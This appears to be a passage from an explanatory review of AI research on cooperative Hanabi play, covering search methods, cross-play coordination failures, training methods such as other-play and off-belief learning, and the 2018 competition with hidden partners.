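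A poor blueprint also limits the score that search can reach in two-player games. Hu and colleagues applied SPARTA to an agent after one hour of training, and its average score rose from 15.38 to 19.53. After 20 hours of training, the same kind of agent averaged 24.08 without search.

### Replacing the list of hands

SPARTA's list of possible hands grows quickly with the number of cards in each hand. When Hu and colleagues gave each player six cards instead of five, the time per game rose from 215 to 1,747 seconds. With seven cards, the list did not fit in 64 gigabytes of memory.

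Learned Belief Search replaces the list with a neural network that predicts a player's hand. The network learns from games that the blueprint plays with itself. It predicts one card at a time, from oldest to newest, basing each prediction on the cards it has already predicted. The searching player samples hands from this network and rejects any that contradict what she can see.

The method can also stop each simulation after a few moves and use the blueprint's estimate of the points still to come. The table shows two-player self-play under strict scoring, with one searching player and the blueprint that trained for 20 hours.

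| Method (2021) | Average score | Time per game |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint alone | 24.08 | under 1 second |
| Learned belief, simulating 1 move | 24.26 | 6 seconds |
| Learned belief, simulating 16 moves | 24.48 | 47 seconds |
| Learned belief, simulating to the end | 24.42 | 121 seconds |
| SPARTA | 24.52 | 215 seconds |

With 16 simulated moves, the learned method achieves about nine tenths of SPARTA's gain in less than a quarter of the time. At roughly 30 searches per game, each searched move takes about a second and a half. Simulating to the end of the game takes longer and scores slightly worse. Hu and colleagues suspect that this is because longer simulations reach positions that were rare in training, where the network's predictions are less reliable.

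A larger blueprint trained for 72 hours averaged 24.42 alone, 24.62 with Learned Belief Search and 24.66 with SPARTA. The last figure is slightly above SPARTA's earlier 24.61, although only one player searched.

### Changing the policy during the game

When Ana searches with SPARTA, she assumes Ben will follow the blueprint, so she can't discover a new signal that works only if he responds in a new way. Learning agents face the same obstacle in training. Checking every joint plan for just one move by each player would mean comparing about 20²⁰ plans.

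*Scalable Online Planning via Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (2021) avoids checking them one by one. During the game, the program briefly resumes training the blueprint's network on simulated games that start from the current position. It then compares the new policy with the old one in 10,000 simulated games and adopts the new one for the next move or moves if it is sufficiently better.

In a joint search, the simulations start from the public belief, so each player could in principle repeat the training and arrive at the same new policy. In the experiments, the program trained the policy once and gave it to both players because this was simpler to engineer.

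The table compares the methods, each tested on 2,000 two-player self-play games. The scoring is probably strict, as in the same research group's earlier experiments. In the harder version, the team can have at most two information tokens instead of eight.

| Method (2021) | Normal game | Two-token game |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint alone | 24.23 (63.2%) | 22.99 (17.5%) |
| SPARTA, one player searches | 24.57 (73.9%) | 23.60 (25.9%) |
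| SPARTA, both search | 24.61 (75.5%) | 23.67 (26.9%) |
| Fine-tuning, one player searches | 24.59 (75.1%) | 23.61 (27.9%) |
| Fine-tuning, joint search | 24.62 (75.9%) | 23.76 (31.0%) |

In the normal game, the differences between the search methods are small enough that they could be due to chance. Joint fine-tuning has a clearer advantage in the game with two hint tokens, especially in how often it achieves a perfect score. This suggests that coordinated changes matter more when hints are scarcer.

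Fine-tuning takes much more computation than SPARTA, though. SPARTA with one searching player takes 4 seconds per move on five processor cores and one graphics processor. Fine-tuning for one player takes 69 seconds when it looks one move ahead and 88 seconds when it looks three ahead, on 20 cores and two graphics processors. Joint fine-tuning takes 180 seconds per move.

### Letting everyone search cheaply

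Sokota, Farina and colleagues (2023), in *The Update-Equivalence Framework for Decision-Time Planning*, found a way for all players to search without reproducing each other's searches. Their method keeps every player close to the blueprint, so that the partners' beliefs stay roughly accurate. It gives each move a weight:

new weight of a move = blueprint's probability × e^(η × estimated score)

The player makes the move with the highest weight. The number η controls how far search can depart from the blueprint. If the blueprint discards 90 per cent of the time and hints 10 per cent of the time, and η is 10, the player chooses the hint only if its estimated score is at least 0.22 points higher than the discard's. If those probabilities are 99 and 1 per cent, the hint's estimated score must be at least 0.46 points higher. SPARTA's threshold of 0.05 is the same however strongly the blueprint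 prefers a move.

Sokota and colleagues prove that if all players make such changes together, the expected score doesn't fall, provided η is small enough and the estimates are exact. In two-player Hanabi, their method matched or beat the methods based on public beliefs while using about a hundredth of the search time. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) uses a similar penalty to keep search close to human play.

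Ataraxos uses this approach with a learned belief network and 10,000 simulations per decision. Its self-play averages show how much each stage adds. The scoring is probably strict, because the program builds on Learned Belief Search.

| Players | No search | One player searches | All search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.45 | 24.61 | 24.65 |
| 3 | 24.61 | 24.78 | 24.86 |
| 4 | 24.47 | 24.68 | 24.85 |
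| 5 | 23.49 | 24.01 | 24.41 |

Search adds 0.2 points with two players and 0.9 with five, where the blueprint leaves more room for improvement. Training took only three days on one graphics processor for each team size.

Sokota and colleagues' claim to a new state of the art is also doubtful for two players. They compare Ataraxos with the 24.62 from joint fine-tuning, but the 24.66 that SPARTA reached with the larger blueprint in 2021 is just as good as Ataraxos's score. For teams of three, four and five, Grooten and colleagues list averages of 24.83, 24.96 and 24.94 for WTFWThat, which uses hand-written conventions, combined with SPARTA search. Ataraxos beats only the three-player average.

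### Is self-play superhuman?

With search, AI play in two-player Hanabi is probably superhuman, but the evidence is thin. Hu and colleagues include self-play Hanabi among the games in which search has led to superhuman performance, citing SPARTA. Lerer and colleagues were more cautious in the SPARTA paper, reporting that no reliable statistics exist for top human players.

Instead, they talked to highly experienced players, who suggested that the best might get a perfect score in 60 to 70 per cent of two-player games if that were their goal. SAD with SPARTA reached 75.5 per cent in 2020, and Ataraxos later reached 77.5 per cent. Both programs aim for a high average score, which can mean avoiding risks that would produce more perfect games, so the comparison may understate their strength. But the human figure is an estimate from conversations, and an error of ten percentage points would erase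 most or all of the lead.

In the games that Fukushima and colleagues analysed, pairs of people averaged far fewer points than the best agents, but this single collection is weak evidence of how well the best human teams play.

Records of expert games can also mislead if players abandon games. If a pair starts 100 games, gets a perfect score in 60 and abandons 30 others once 25 points are out of reach, a record of only the finished games would show a success rate of 86 per cent (60 of 70) rather than 60. Counting abandoned games as zero would make the pair's average score lower than if they had played on. Selection can also distort the figures, for example if practised pairs contribute most of the games or players share only their best results. The agents' averages include every game in a test, so a fair comparison would need human teams to finish every game they start, preferably with the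 same shuffles as the agents.

With four or five players, hand-written bots already scored close to the maximum of 25 without learning or search, so near-perfect scores in those games are not a sign of progress in either. How AI compares with people also depends on whether the human team may use a hat-guessing code, which many players would reject.

Nobody knows how much room for improvement is left. The highest possible average score is below 25 because some shuffles make a perfect game impossible, but Lerer and colleagues report that its value is unknown. With two players, Jeff Wu's cheating program gets a perfect score about 11 percentage points more often than Ataraxos, though part of that difference may be unavoidable for players who can't see their own hands.

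## Why do agents that excel with copies of themselves fail with strangers?

Agents that average more than 20 points with copies of themselves can score close to zero when paired with each other. They depend on conventions, and separate training runs usually produce different ones.

### Mixed teams in 2019

Bard and colleagues took the ten best of the 50 actor-critic agents they had trained independently for two-player games, added the best Rainbow agent, and had every pair play 1,000 games under strict scoring. Each agent averaged at least 20 points with its own copy. Scores fell sharply in mixed pairs, and some agents scored essentially zero with every partner except their own copy. Bellemare called the size of the drop an important shortcoming of existing agents.

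In the four-player version, one agent joined three copies of another. A single stranger at the table was enough to cause a similar collapse.

These agents could not learn from a partner's earlier games, so the test only measured whether their conventions happened to be compatible. Hand-written conventions did not solve the problem, since SmartBot, which relies on them, also failed badly when paired with actor-critic agents.

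*Behavioral Differences is the Key of Ad-hoc Team Cooperation in Multiplayer Games* (2023) reports a less extreme version of the same problem, with some mixed pairs succeeding and others failing. The more differently two agents behaved, the lower they tended to score together.

### Two good codes that don't mix

Suppose one training run ends with a code in which a red hint means "play your newest card" and a blue hint means "discard your newest card", and another run ends with the same code but with red and blue swapped. The two codes are equally good, because swapping two colours throughout a game changes nothing else about it.

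Ana comes from the first run and Ben from the second. The green stack is at 2 and the others are at 1. Ben's older cards include a red one and a blue one, so Ana can give either hint.

| Ben's newest card | Ana's hint | A copy of Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green 3, which is playable | Red | plays it and scores | discards it |
| Yellow 1, which is useless | Blue | discards it and regains a token | plays it and loses a life |

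Ben correctly learns which of his cards are red or blue, but he still misunderstands what Ana wants. Three blue hints like the one in the table would end the game with a score of zero.

Hu and colleagues found a similar clash between two agents trained with SAD. One agent hinted a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", but the other took that hint to mean "play your second card".

If each of the five colours carries a different message, there are 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 ways to match colours to messages. If two runs each produce one of these matchings at random, they have a 1 in 120 chance of agreeing on all five colours, and on average they agree on only one.

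### Other-play

Other-play, the training method that Hu and colleagues introduced in 2020, prevents agents from using such codes. In every training game, each player gets a separate random relabelling of the colours, so Ana's red may be Ben's yellow. When she hints red, he receives a yellow hint about the same cards. The relabelling also applies to the stacks and discards, so each player still sees a normal game.

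If the agents try to make red mean "play your newest card", Ben will see Ana's red hint as red in only one game out of five, so the code is too unreliable to be worth learning. The relabelling doesn't change which cards a hint points at, which rank it names, or whether it names a colour or a rank. The program doesn't relabel ranks because they aren't interchangeable, since a 1 has to be played before a 2.

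Other-play maximises the average of J(π¹, φ(π²)) instead of the self-play score J(π¹, π²), where J is the expected score and φ is one of the 120 colour relabellings, chosen at random. Hu and colleagues prove that this is the best training method for strangers to agree on if they have no shared names for the colours. If one of them uses it, the other can't gain by using a different one.

Each version of the method produced 12 two-player agents, from three training runs of each of four network designs. Every pair played 10,000 games. Lost games probably counted as zero, because a later paper that scores them that way reports the same cross-play average for the same SAD agents.

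| Training (2020) | Self-play | Cross-play | Cross-play without the worst agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 3.02 |
| SAD with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 | 18.28 |
| SAD with the auxiliary task | 24.09 | 17.65 | 21.09 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 | 22.49 |

Other-play greatly improved cross-play scores and barely lowered self-play scores. But SAD's auxiliary task, in which agents make predictions about their own cards, helped even more on its own. Hu and colleagues think it encourages agents to act on the literal content of hints and on confident predictions. Adding other-play to the auxiliary task raised the cross-play average by 4.4 points, but by only 1.4 when the worst agent in each group is left out, so much of the added gain came from avoiding one bad outcome.

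Other-play needs a programmer to specify what is interchangeable, which is easy in Hanabi but may not be in other problems. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) describes a way to learn transformations that leave the expected score of good self-play policies unchanged. With only 11 learned transformations, agents cooperated well in cross-play. *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2022) shows that applying colour symmetry to already trained agents can also help.

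### What relabelling leaves open

Relabelling the colours can't disrupt some arbitrary conventions. For example, one of the agents trained with SAD and other-play used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". This agent was the worst partner for the best agent in its group.

A bigger gap arises when agents differ on whether to hint by colour or by rank. In *Off-Belief Learning*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021) trained five agents with other-play, and all five learned to use rank hints to get cards played. They averaged 21.77 points with each other. The researchers then trained another version with extra reward for colour hints early in training, and it learned to use those hints for the same purpose. When the rank-hinting agents played with this version, the average fell to 4.05.

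### Off-belief learning

Off-belief learning, the method introduced in that paper, controls how agents interpret each other's moves. It starts with a fixed base policy, usually one that moves at random. The agent interprets every past move as if the base policy had made it, but expects all future moves to come from the policy it is learning.

A random player's choices reveal nothing, so the agent can use only the literal content of hints. It can still learn to give useful hints because it expects its partner to act sensibly on the information in them.

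During training, the agent makes a move in an actual game and also in an imagined version of it. For the imagined version, a separate network generates a hand that the agent might hold if all earlier moves had come from the base policy. The partner replies to the move in this version, and the program uses the result to update the agent's estimate of the move's value. Meanwhile, the actual game continues.

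The result of this training is called level 1. It can then serve as the base policy for level 2, and so on. Suppose Ana gives a hint that identifies one of Ben's cards as green, and the literal content leaves a 25 per cent chance that the card is playable. At level 1, Ben keeps to this figure. But level 1 players prefer useful hints. If they would give this hint 60 per cent of the time when the card is playable and 20 per cent of the time when it isn't, then at level 2 Ben calculates:

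P(playable | hint) = (0.25 × 0.6) / (0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.2) = 0.5.

These invented frequencies show how a hint can gain meaning beyond its literal content without an arbitrary code. A green hint suggests a playable card because giving that hint was already more useful when the card was playable.

Hu and colleagues prove that a given base policy leads to only one level 1 policy. The agent chooses each move with the probability

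π₁(a | τ) = exp(Q(a | τ) / T) / Σ exp(Q(a′ | τ) / T),

where Q is the expected score after a move, the sum covers all legal moves and T is a fixed number that controls how strongly the agent prefers better moves. On the last turn, the base policy determines what the player believes about the hidden cards, and this fixes the value of each move. The last turn then fixes the values for the turn before it, and so on back to the start. Separate runs have no arbitrary choices to make differently, although errors in the networks can still cause small differences.

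The table shows two-player averages under strict scoring. Each method has five training runs, except SAD, for which the researchers used the 12 agents from 2020.

| Agent (2021) | Self-play | Cross-play | With a rank-hinting agent | With a colour-hinting agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 7.29 | 0.18 |
| Other-play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 22.81 | 4.05 |
| Off-belief, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 10.83 | 13.21 |
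| Off-belief, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 15.99 | 18.74 |
| Off-belief, level 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 | 15.61 | 20.68 |
| Off-belief, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 14.46 | 21.78 |

A Level 1 team scores almost 21 points without conventions. Both colour and rank are known for more than 60 per cent of the cards it plays. Only the rank is known for another 28 per cent, but those cards are safe to play whatever their colour.

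Level 4 matches other-play in self-play and loses only a third of a point in cross-play. However, moving from level 2 to level 4 raises the score by three points with the colour-hinting agent and lowers it by 1.5 with the rank-hinting one. Other-play's high score with the rank-hinting agent isn't evidence of flexibility, because that partner is one of the five other-play agents.

With three players, level 4 averaged 23.02 in cross-play, compared with 17.36 for other-play.

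Off-belief learning would fail in the earlier game with ten levers, which other-play solves. If the players chose in turn without seeing each other's choice, the second would assume that the first had picked at random. The second player would then prefer the nine levers worth 1 point to the one worth 0.9, but would have no reason to choose any one of the nine over the others. The method works in Hanabi because hints have literal content from which meaning can develop.

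### K-level training

K-level training also builds up meaning in levels, but each level learns to play with the one below it, starting with level 1, which learns to play with a random partner. Unlike off-belief learning, K-level training assumes the partner will stay at the lower level in future moves too.

In a small game from the off-belief paper, Ana sees whether a hidden pet is a cat or a dog, and Ben has to guess. A right guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Ana can switch on a lamp without losing points, give up 5 points to let Ben see the pet, or end the game and take 1 point. Self-play agents use the lamp as a code and earn 10 with their own copies, but with a separately trained partner they lose 10 about half the time. At level 1, off-belief learning finds the safe solution, in which Ana shows Ben the pet and they earn 5 points. A level 1 agent trained with a partner that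 acts at random ends the game instead, because Ben might guess wrong even after seeing the pet.

In 2020, Hu and colleagues reported that k-level training had failed to produce good cross-play in Hanabi. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (Cui, Hu and colleagues, 2022) compared training the levels one after another with training them all at once, and found that the training schedule largely explained the earlier failure. The table shows average two-player scores for level 5 under strict scoring.

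| Schedule | Self-play | Cross-play | With its own level 4 | With level 4 from other runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One level after another | 16.97 | 17.17 | 22.77 | 17.04 |
| All levels at once | 22.29 | 22.14 | 23.47 | 23.16 |

When the levels are trained one after another, the level 5 agent learns the habits of one particular level 4 agent. It loses all its lives in 0.4 per cent of games with that agent, but in about 20 per cent of games with level 4 agents from other training runs. When all levels train together, the level 4 partner keeps changing, so the level 5 agent has to cope with many versions of it. With level 4 agents from other runs, it then loses all its lives in 0.6 per cent of games.

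A partner that changes during training is also harder to read. Cui and colleagues trained networks to guess hidden cards from level 1's moves, and the prediction error was 1.70 when the moves came from versions saved during training, compared with 1.58 when they came from the final version alone. The changing moves make it harder for level 2 to learn an arbitrary code, so it relies more on the literal content of hints.

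Cui and colleagues then trained an additional agent to play with all the levels, mostly the highest two. It averaged 23.40 in self-play and 23.29 in cross-play, close to off-belief learning's scores. With the colour-hinting and rank-hinting agents it averaged 17.62 and 17.01, which is below off-belief level 4 for colour-hinting but above it for rank-hinting. The method needs neither a list of symmetries nor a simulator that can start from an imagined hand.

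### Training with varied partners

An agent that trains with many kinds of partner may learn to recognise and adapt to them. Canaan, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *Generating and Adapting to Diverse Ad-Hoc Cooperation Agents in Hanabi*, used an evolutionary search to look for good agents with many styles of play. They also designed a simple strategy that adjusts to the style a partner seems to have. MIT Lincoln Laboratory reports that training with varied teammates improved an agent's play with unfamiliar AI partners in Hanabi.

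It is hard to train partners that differ in useful ways. One approach, which *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents* (2023) calls adversarial diversity, rewards agents for scoring high with their own partner and low with other agents' partners. But an agent can earn this reward through sabotage. Suppose a sensible reply earns 10 points with the agent's own partner and 8 with others, while a sabotaging reply earns 9 and 0. If the program subtracts the second score from the first, the sensible reply is worth 2 and the sabotaging one 9. The agents then look diverse only because they refuse to cooperate with other agents' partners.

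*Adversarial Diversity in Hanabi* (Cui, Lupu and colleagues, 2023) introduces ADVERSITY, a method for turn-based games that tries to produce skilled, diverse agents that don't sabotage games with strangers. It relies on the fact that different deals and moves can look the same to a player who can't see everything. This makes it harder for an agent to tell its own partner from a stranger and play badly only with the stranger. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) presents a rival method but acknowledges that ADVERSITY has the advantage in Hanabi.

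ADVERSITY can still fail in principle. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) gives a small theoretical example in which agents prefer sabotage even though they receive only one observation. They don't need to recognise a stranger, because a move that is slightly worse with their own partner is enough to ruin the result with others. The example doesn't show how often ADVERSITY fails in Hanabi.

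### Ready-made conventions and different team sizes

Bredell and colleagues (2024) give agents conventions as ready-made actions based on human play. The agents still learn when to use these actions, but each one means the same thing in every training run. A partner who doesn't know the conventions may still misunderstand the agents.

A team can also be unfamiliar because of its size. Learning agents usually receive the position as a list of numbers whose length depends on the number of players, so a two-player agent can't simply join a three-player game. R3D2, an agent from 2025, receives the position as text instead, which allows the same agent to play with teams of different sizes.

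### Is another training run really a stranger?

In these tests, the runs of off-belief learning and k-level training differ mainly in their random seeds, the numbers that determine a program's random choices. Agents from different developers would also differ in many details of their code and settings, so cross-play between seeds could make a method look more reliable than it is.

In August 2026, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues tested this for other-play in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, using Yokai, a game that other researchers had proposed as an alternative to Hanabi. They created 22 versions of the training program, with different networks, learning rates and other settings, and ran each with eight seeds. They excluded half of the versions because the resulting agents were too weak even in self-play.

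In the remaining 11, agents averaged 4.89 points with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from other versions. The 95 per cent confidence intervals overlap (4.61 to 5.17 and 4.75 to 4.94), so these details made no measurable difference.

This makes the usual test more credible, but the result may not carry over to Hanabi. In the 2020 experiments, SAD agents trained with other-play cooperated almost perfectly with the simplest network and less well with more complex ones. Among agents trained with the auxiliary task but without other-play, the one Hu and colleagues chose for its good cross-play averaged 20.99 with partners that differed only in seed. The average across all four network designs was 17.65. Choosing a good agent explains part of this gap, but network design may also contribute.

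Other-play's 22.07 came from a harder test than off-belief learning's 23.76 or k-level training's 23.29, because that test included four network designs. In theory, off-belief learning should be less sensitive to details like network design, because it has only one correct solution, but Wolski and colleagues didn't test it.

Wolski and colleagues also point out that researchers usually pair every training run with every other, so a few weak runs affect many of the results. In one version of the Yokai program, three of the eight runs produced noticeably weaker agents than the rest. Pairing all eight agents with each other would put at least one weak agent in 18 of the 28 pairs. Wolski and colleagues avoided this by using each run only once per comparison. Off-belief learning and k-level training had only five runs each in Hanabi, so the half-point difference between their cross-play scores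 is less certain than the published margins of error suggest.

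## What did competitions with unknown partners show?

In a competition, the organisers choose the partners and entrants submit their agents without knowing which ones they will meet, whereas researchers who run their own cross-play tests choose the partners themselves. The first Hanabi competition was held at the IEEE Conference on Computational Intelligence and Games in 2018. The best agent averaged about 13 points with hidden partners, far more than many learning agents score with unfamiliar partners. The score was probably higher because most of the hidden partners took hints literally and had no conventions that could clash.

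*The 2018 Hanabi competition* (Walton-Rivers, Williams and Bartle, 2019) describes two tracks. In the Mirror track, each agent played with copies of itself. In the Mixed track, it joined copies of one of seven partner programs, which the organisers kept secret. Each agent played 250 shuffles for each number of players from two to five. In the Mixed track, it repeated these with every partner, for a total of 7,000 games. Agents had 40 milliseconds per move and kept no memory between games. The organisers used partial scoring.

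James Goodman won both tracks with programs that he describes in *Re-determinizing Information Set Monte Carlo Tree Search in Hanabi* (2019). A team led from New York University came second, using methods that Canaan, Togelius and colleagues (2018) explain in *Evolving Agents for the Hanabi 2018 CIG Competition*. The only other entry was a renamed copy of the organisers' random player, which they kept in the results for comparison. The table shows averages over all four team sizes.

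| Entry (2018) | Mirror track | Mixed track |
|---|---|---|
| Goodman | 20.57 | 13.24 |
| Canaan and colleagues | 17.52 | 12.85 |
| Random player | 1.27 | 5.12 |

### Partners made of rules

The competition grew out of a test that Walton-Rivers, Williams and colleagues described in *Evaluating and Modelling Hanabi-Playing Agents* (2017). Their agents go down an ordered list of rules and follow the first one that applies. One agent, IGGI, plays a card if it is sure the card fits. Otherwise it hints at a useful card, discards a card it knows to be useless or, as a last resort, discards its oldest card.

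Piers, a variant of IGGI, takes more risks. While the team has more than one life, it plays any card with at least a 60 per cent chance of fitting and, once the deck is empty, its most promising card whatever the odds. Flawed, a deliberately weak agent, plays cards with only a 25 per cent chance of fitting and gives random hints. A good partner can limit the damage by telling Flawed which of its cards are playable.

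In the 2017 test, which used the framework that later ran the competition, each agent played 11,200 games with seven rule-based partners, in teams of two to five. Piers had the highest average, 11.18 points. Walton-Rivers and colleagues also gave a search program an exact copy of its partner's policy. With three, four and five players, it beat every other agent, but by only 0.4 to 0.7 points. With two players, it averaged 8.36, compared with 11.91 for Piers. The search was weak because it chose its own moves at random when simulating the rest of a game, so the test may understate how much it helps to know a partner's policy.

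### Evolving the order of the rules

Canaan and colleagues used a program to find the order of the rules. The program started with 200 random lists, tested each in simulated games, and combined and altered the better ones to make new lists. It repeated this for 500 generations. The researchers evolved some lists to play with copies of themselves and others to play with the seven partners from the 2017 test.

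They also wrote new rules. Under one, an agent plays a card that a teammate has just hinted at, assuming the hint was a request to play it. Under another, the agent chooses hints that point at as many playable cards, or as few unplayable ones, as possible. The table shows averages over two to five players under partial scoring.

| Best lists (2018) | With copies | With the seven partners |
|---|---|---|
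| Existing rules | 18.38 | 11.45 |
| New rules added | 19.07 | 11.50 |
| Separate lists for two players and for larger teams | 19.32 | 11.65 |

The new rules added 0.69 points when an agent played with copies of itself but only 0.05 with other partners. A version of the rule about playing a hinted card came first in 24 of the 30 best rule lists for play with copies, but in only 13 of the 30 best for mixed teams. Canaan and colleagues suggest that the rule is less reliable in mixed teams because some partners hint at random.

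### Goodman's tree search

Goodman's Mirror entry uses Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations by simulating many games and spends more time on promising moves. At each point in the tree, it next tries the move with the highest value of

V + C√(ln N / n),

where V is the move's average result so far, n is how often the program has tried it, N is the number of visits to this position and C controls how much the program explores. Goodman scales scores to lie between 0 and 1 and sets C to 0.1. Suppose that after 100 visits, a hint has averaged 0.70 in 60 tries and a discard 0.67 in 10. The formula gives 0.728 for the hint and 0.738 for the discard, so the program tries the discard next even though its average is lower.

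Hidden cards cause a problem for this kind of search. Ana doesn't know her own hand, so the standard version samples a possible hand for her at the start of each simulated game, but it leaves Ben's hand as Ana sees it. Suppose Ben holds a playable red 2 and has received no hints. The simulated Ben scores whenever he plays that card, with or without a hint, so Ana's program rates a hint about it as a waste of a token.

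Goodman's program deals Ben a new hand whenever the simulation reaches his turn, choosing at random from the hands that fit the hints he has received. If only 20 per cent of the cards he might be holding are playable, he now loses a life in four out of five simulated attempts. If a hint about 2s would raise this share to 60 per cent, the simulations show that the hint is worth giving.

The program then restores Ben's real hand as far as it can. If the simulated Ben has played a yellow 5 that he doesn't hold, the card stays on the table or in the discard pile, and the simulation continues from an impossible position. Goodman calls this a significant theoretical weakness.

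The table shows four-player self-play averages under partial scoring, with one second per move. A simple rule-based policy completes each simulated game.

| Moves the search considers | Standard sampling | Goodman's resampling |
|---|---|---|
| All legal moves (up to 32) | 16.79 | 16.85 |
| Up to 9 moves proposed by rules | 8.30 | 19.41 |

Resampling made almost no difference until Goodman also restricted the search to sensible moves. With all moves allowed, both searches scored slightly below the rule-based policy alone, which averaged 17.20. Goodman then added a convention that a hint identifying a single card in the next player's hand means "play this card", which raised the average score from 19.41 to 20.20.

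The competition allowed only 40 milliseconds per move, too little for this search. Goodman therefore recorded games played with up to 30 seconds per move and trained a small neural network on them to predict the final score. The program could then use the network's predictions instead of simulating games to the end.

### Guessing which policy a partner follows

For the Mixed track, Goodman used a different program that doesn't resample hands. It searches only over its own moves and predicts its partners' moves from a list of ten known policies. Eight of these, including IGGI, Piers and Flawed, came from the organisers' framework, and Goodman added two of his own.

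The program keeps a probability for each policy and updates it after every move with Bayes' rule:

P(policy | move) ∝ P(policy) × P(move | policy).

A neural network estimates how well the move fits each policy. For each simulated game, the program draws a policy for every partner according to the current probabilities and uses it to choose that partner's moves.

At the start of each game, the agent assigns almost all the probability for every partner to one of Goodman's own policies, which uses the "play this card" convention. The odds against each of the other policies are e⁴⁰ to 1, or about 2 × 10¹⁷ to 1. If every move by a partner were five times as likely under Piers as under Goodman's policy, the two policies would become equally probable only after 25 moves, late in a two-player game. A move that distinguishes the policies more sharply shifts the odds further, but Goodman capped the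 effect of any one move at a factor of a million, so reaching even odds takes at least three moves. He reports that these starting odds worked better than treating all ten policies as equally likely, even when the partners were a uniform mix.

### Where the winner's lead came from

Most of the secret partners were programs that the entrants already had. The table shows each partner's average score with the three entries across all team sizes, using partial scoring.

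| Partner | On Goodman's list | In Canaan's test pool | Goodman | Canaan | Random player |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IGGI | yes | yes | 17.15 | 17.20 | 7.08 |
| Piers | yes | yes | 18.09 | 17.57 | 6.89 |
| Van den Bergh | yes | yes | 17.54 | 17.10 | 6.93 |
| Flawed | yes | yes | 3.48 | 3.31 | 1.71 |
| Internal | no | yes | 13.10 | 13.72 | 4.52 |
| Evolved | no | no | 18.71 | 18.06 | 7.68 |
| Handcrafted | no | no | 4.61 | 3.01 | 1.00 |

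With the five partners from Canaan's test pool, the two entries scored almost the same, 13.87 and 13.78. Goodman's overall lead of 0.39 points came mostly from the two partners that were new to both teams, and more than half of it came from one of them, Handcrafted. Handcrafted's only rule for playing cards is meant for a finesse. The organisers say it scores very poorly even with copies of itself, and they suspect it can't play effectively with anyone. Without Handcrafted, the lead shrinks to 0.19 points.

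The lead is probably not due to lucky shuffles. In the similar 2017 test, the standard error was 0.06 points over 11,200 games, which suggests a standard error of about 0.1 points for the difference between two entries over 7,000 games. The choice of partners matters more than the shuffles. With only two serious entries, one odd partner had a large influence on the result.

Walton-Rivers and colleagues conclude that Goodman's model of his partners doesn't seem to have raised his score. Canaan's agent, which follows a fixed list of rules and can't adapt to its partners, scored nearly as high. This is because Internal, IGGI, Piers, Van den Bergh and Flawed all judge their cards by the literal content of hints, so their teammates don't need to work out a code. Learning agents often use such codes, which is why many of them fail with unfamiliar partners.

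All seven partners also ran in one code framework, and most shared some rules. Bots from different collections can fail completely when they play together, as some of the imitators in Sarmasi and colleagues' Hanabi Open Agent Dataset (HOAD) did. Even bots with the same name can differ between frameworks. Walton-Rivers's version of Outer hints at any playable card in the next player's hand, while the version that Fukushima and colleagues describe starts with the highest-ranked playable card.

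### What the averages hide and reveal

Partial scoring makes failed teamwork harder to see. A team that loses its third life with 13 points gets the same score as one that finishes the game with 13. The organisers knew that others preferred to score such games as zero, but kept their rule for 2019 to keep the results comparable. Their framework records how many lives are left, but the published tables give only points. The ranking in the Mixed track might have been different under strict scoring, especially since the lead was small.

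Strong teammates can also raise a weak agent's score. The random player averaged 1.79 in two-player Mixed games but 7.45 with five players, because four copies of the partner made most of the moves. The gap between it and Goodman's agent narrowed from 12.2 points to 4.6. Two-player scores are therefore a better measure of the agent's own play.

With two players, Goodman's entry led Canaan's by 2.1 points in the Mirror track, where agents played with copies of themselves, but by only 0.6 in the Mixed track, where they played with other agents. Self-play results alone would not have shown this difference. Each team entered a different program in each track, so this is a comparison of the teams' best attempts at two tasks rather than of one agent in two settings.

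### Measuring a partner's style

A public pool of partners lets anyone repeat a test, but developers can tailor their agents to it. Keeping the pool secret prevents such tailoring, but then others can't reproduce the results. In 2020, Canaan and colleagues proposed a compromise in which the method for generating partners is public but every run produces a new pool. To ensure the partners vary, they describe each one's style with two numbers between 0 and 1.

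Information per play measures how much an agent knows from hints about the cards it plays. It is the average score of those cards, where a card scores 1 if the agent knows both its colour and rank, 0.5 if it knows only one of them and 0 if it knows neither. Communicativeness is the share of turns on which the agent gives a hint, counting only turns that start with a hint token available.

Suppose Ben plays 12 cards, knowing both facts about four of them, one fact about six and nothing about two. His information per play is (8 + 6) / 24 = 0.58. If he hints on 18 of the 32 turns when a token is available, his communicativeness is 18 / 32 = 0.56.

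The earlier *Diverse Agents for Ad-Hoc Cooperation in Hanabi* (2019) used risk aversion instead of information per play. Risk aversion is the average probability, given what the agent knows, that the cards it plays will fit. A partner can't calculate this exactly because the agent sees cards that the partner can't, whereas information per play depends only on what everyone knows. A strong agent can also have low information per play, since a player following a convention may play a card that no hint has pointed at.

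Canaan and colleagues divided each scale into 20 steps, giving 400 possible styles, and evolved the best list of rules they could find for each style. They ran the search three times, with a million candidates per run, and found agents for 310 or 311 styles each time. The agents averaged about 10 points in two-player self-play under partial scoring, and the best in each run averaged about 20. Those best agents had an information per play of 0.70 to 0.80 and a communicativeness of 0.50 to 0.60. The pool has no agents that rarely hint but play only cards they know well, because such agents never learn enough to play a card when paired with copies of themselves, so they score zero.

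### Why adapting made things worse

Canaan and colleagues then built an agent that estimates a partner's style and switches to the list that works best with that style. They compared it with one agent that received the partner's true style from outside the game and another that always used the list that did best on average. The table shows average scores in two-player games with all three pools of partners, under partial scoring.

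| Agent (2020) | Average score |
|---|---|
| Receives the partner's true style | 12.72 |
| Always uses the same list | 12.04 |
| Estimates the partner's style | 10.35 |

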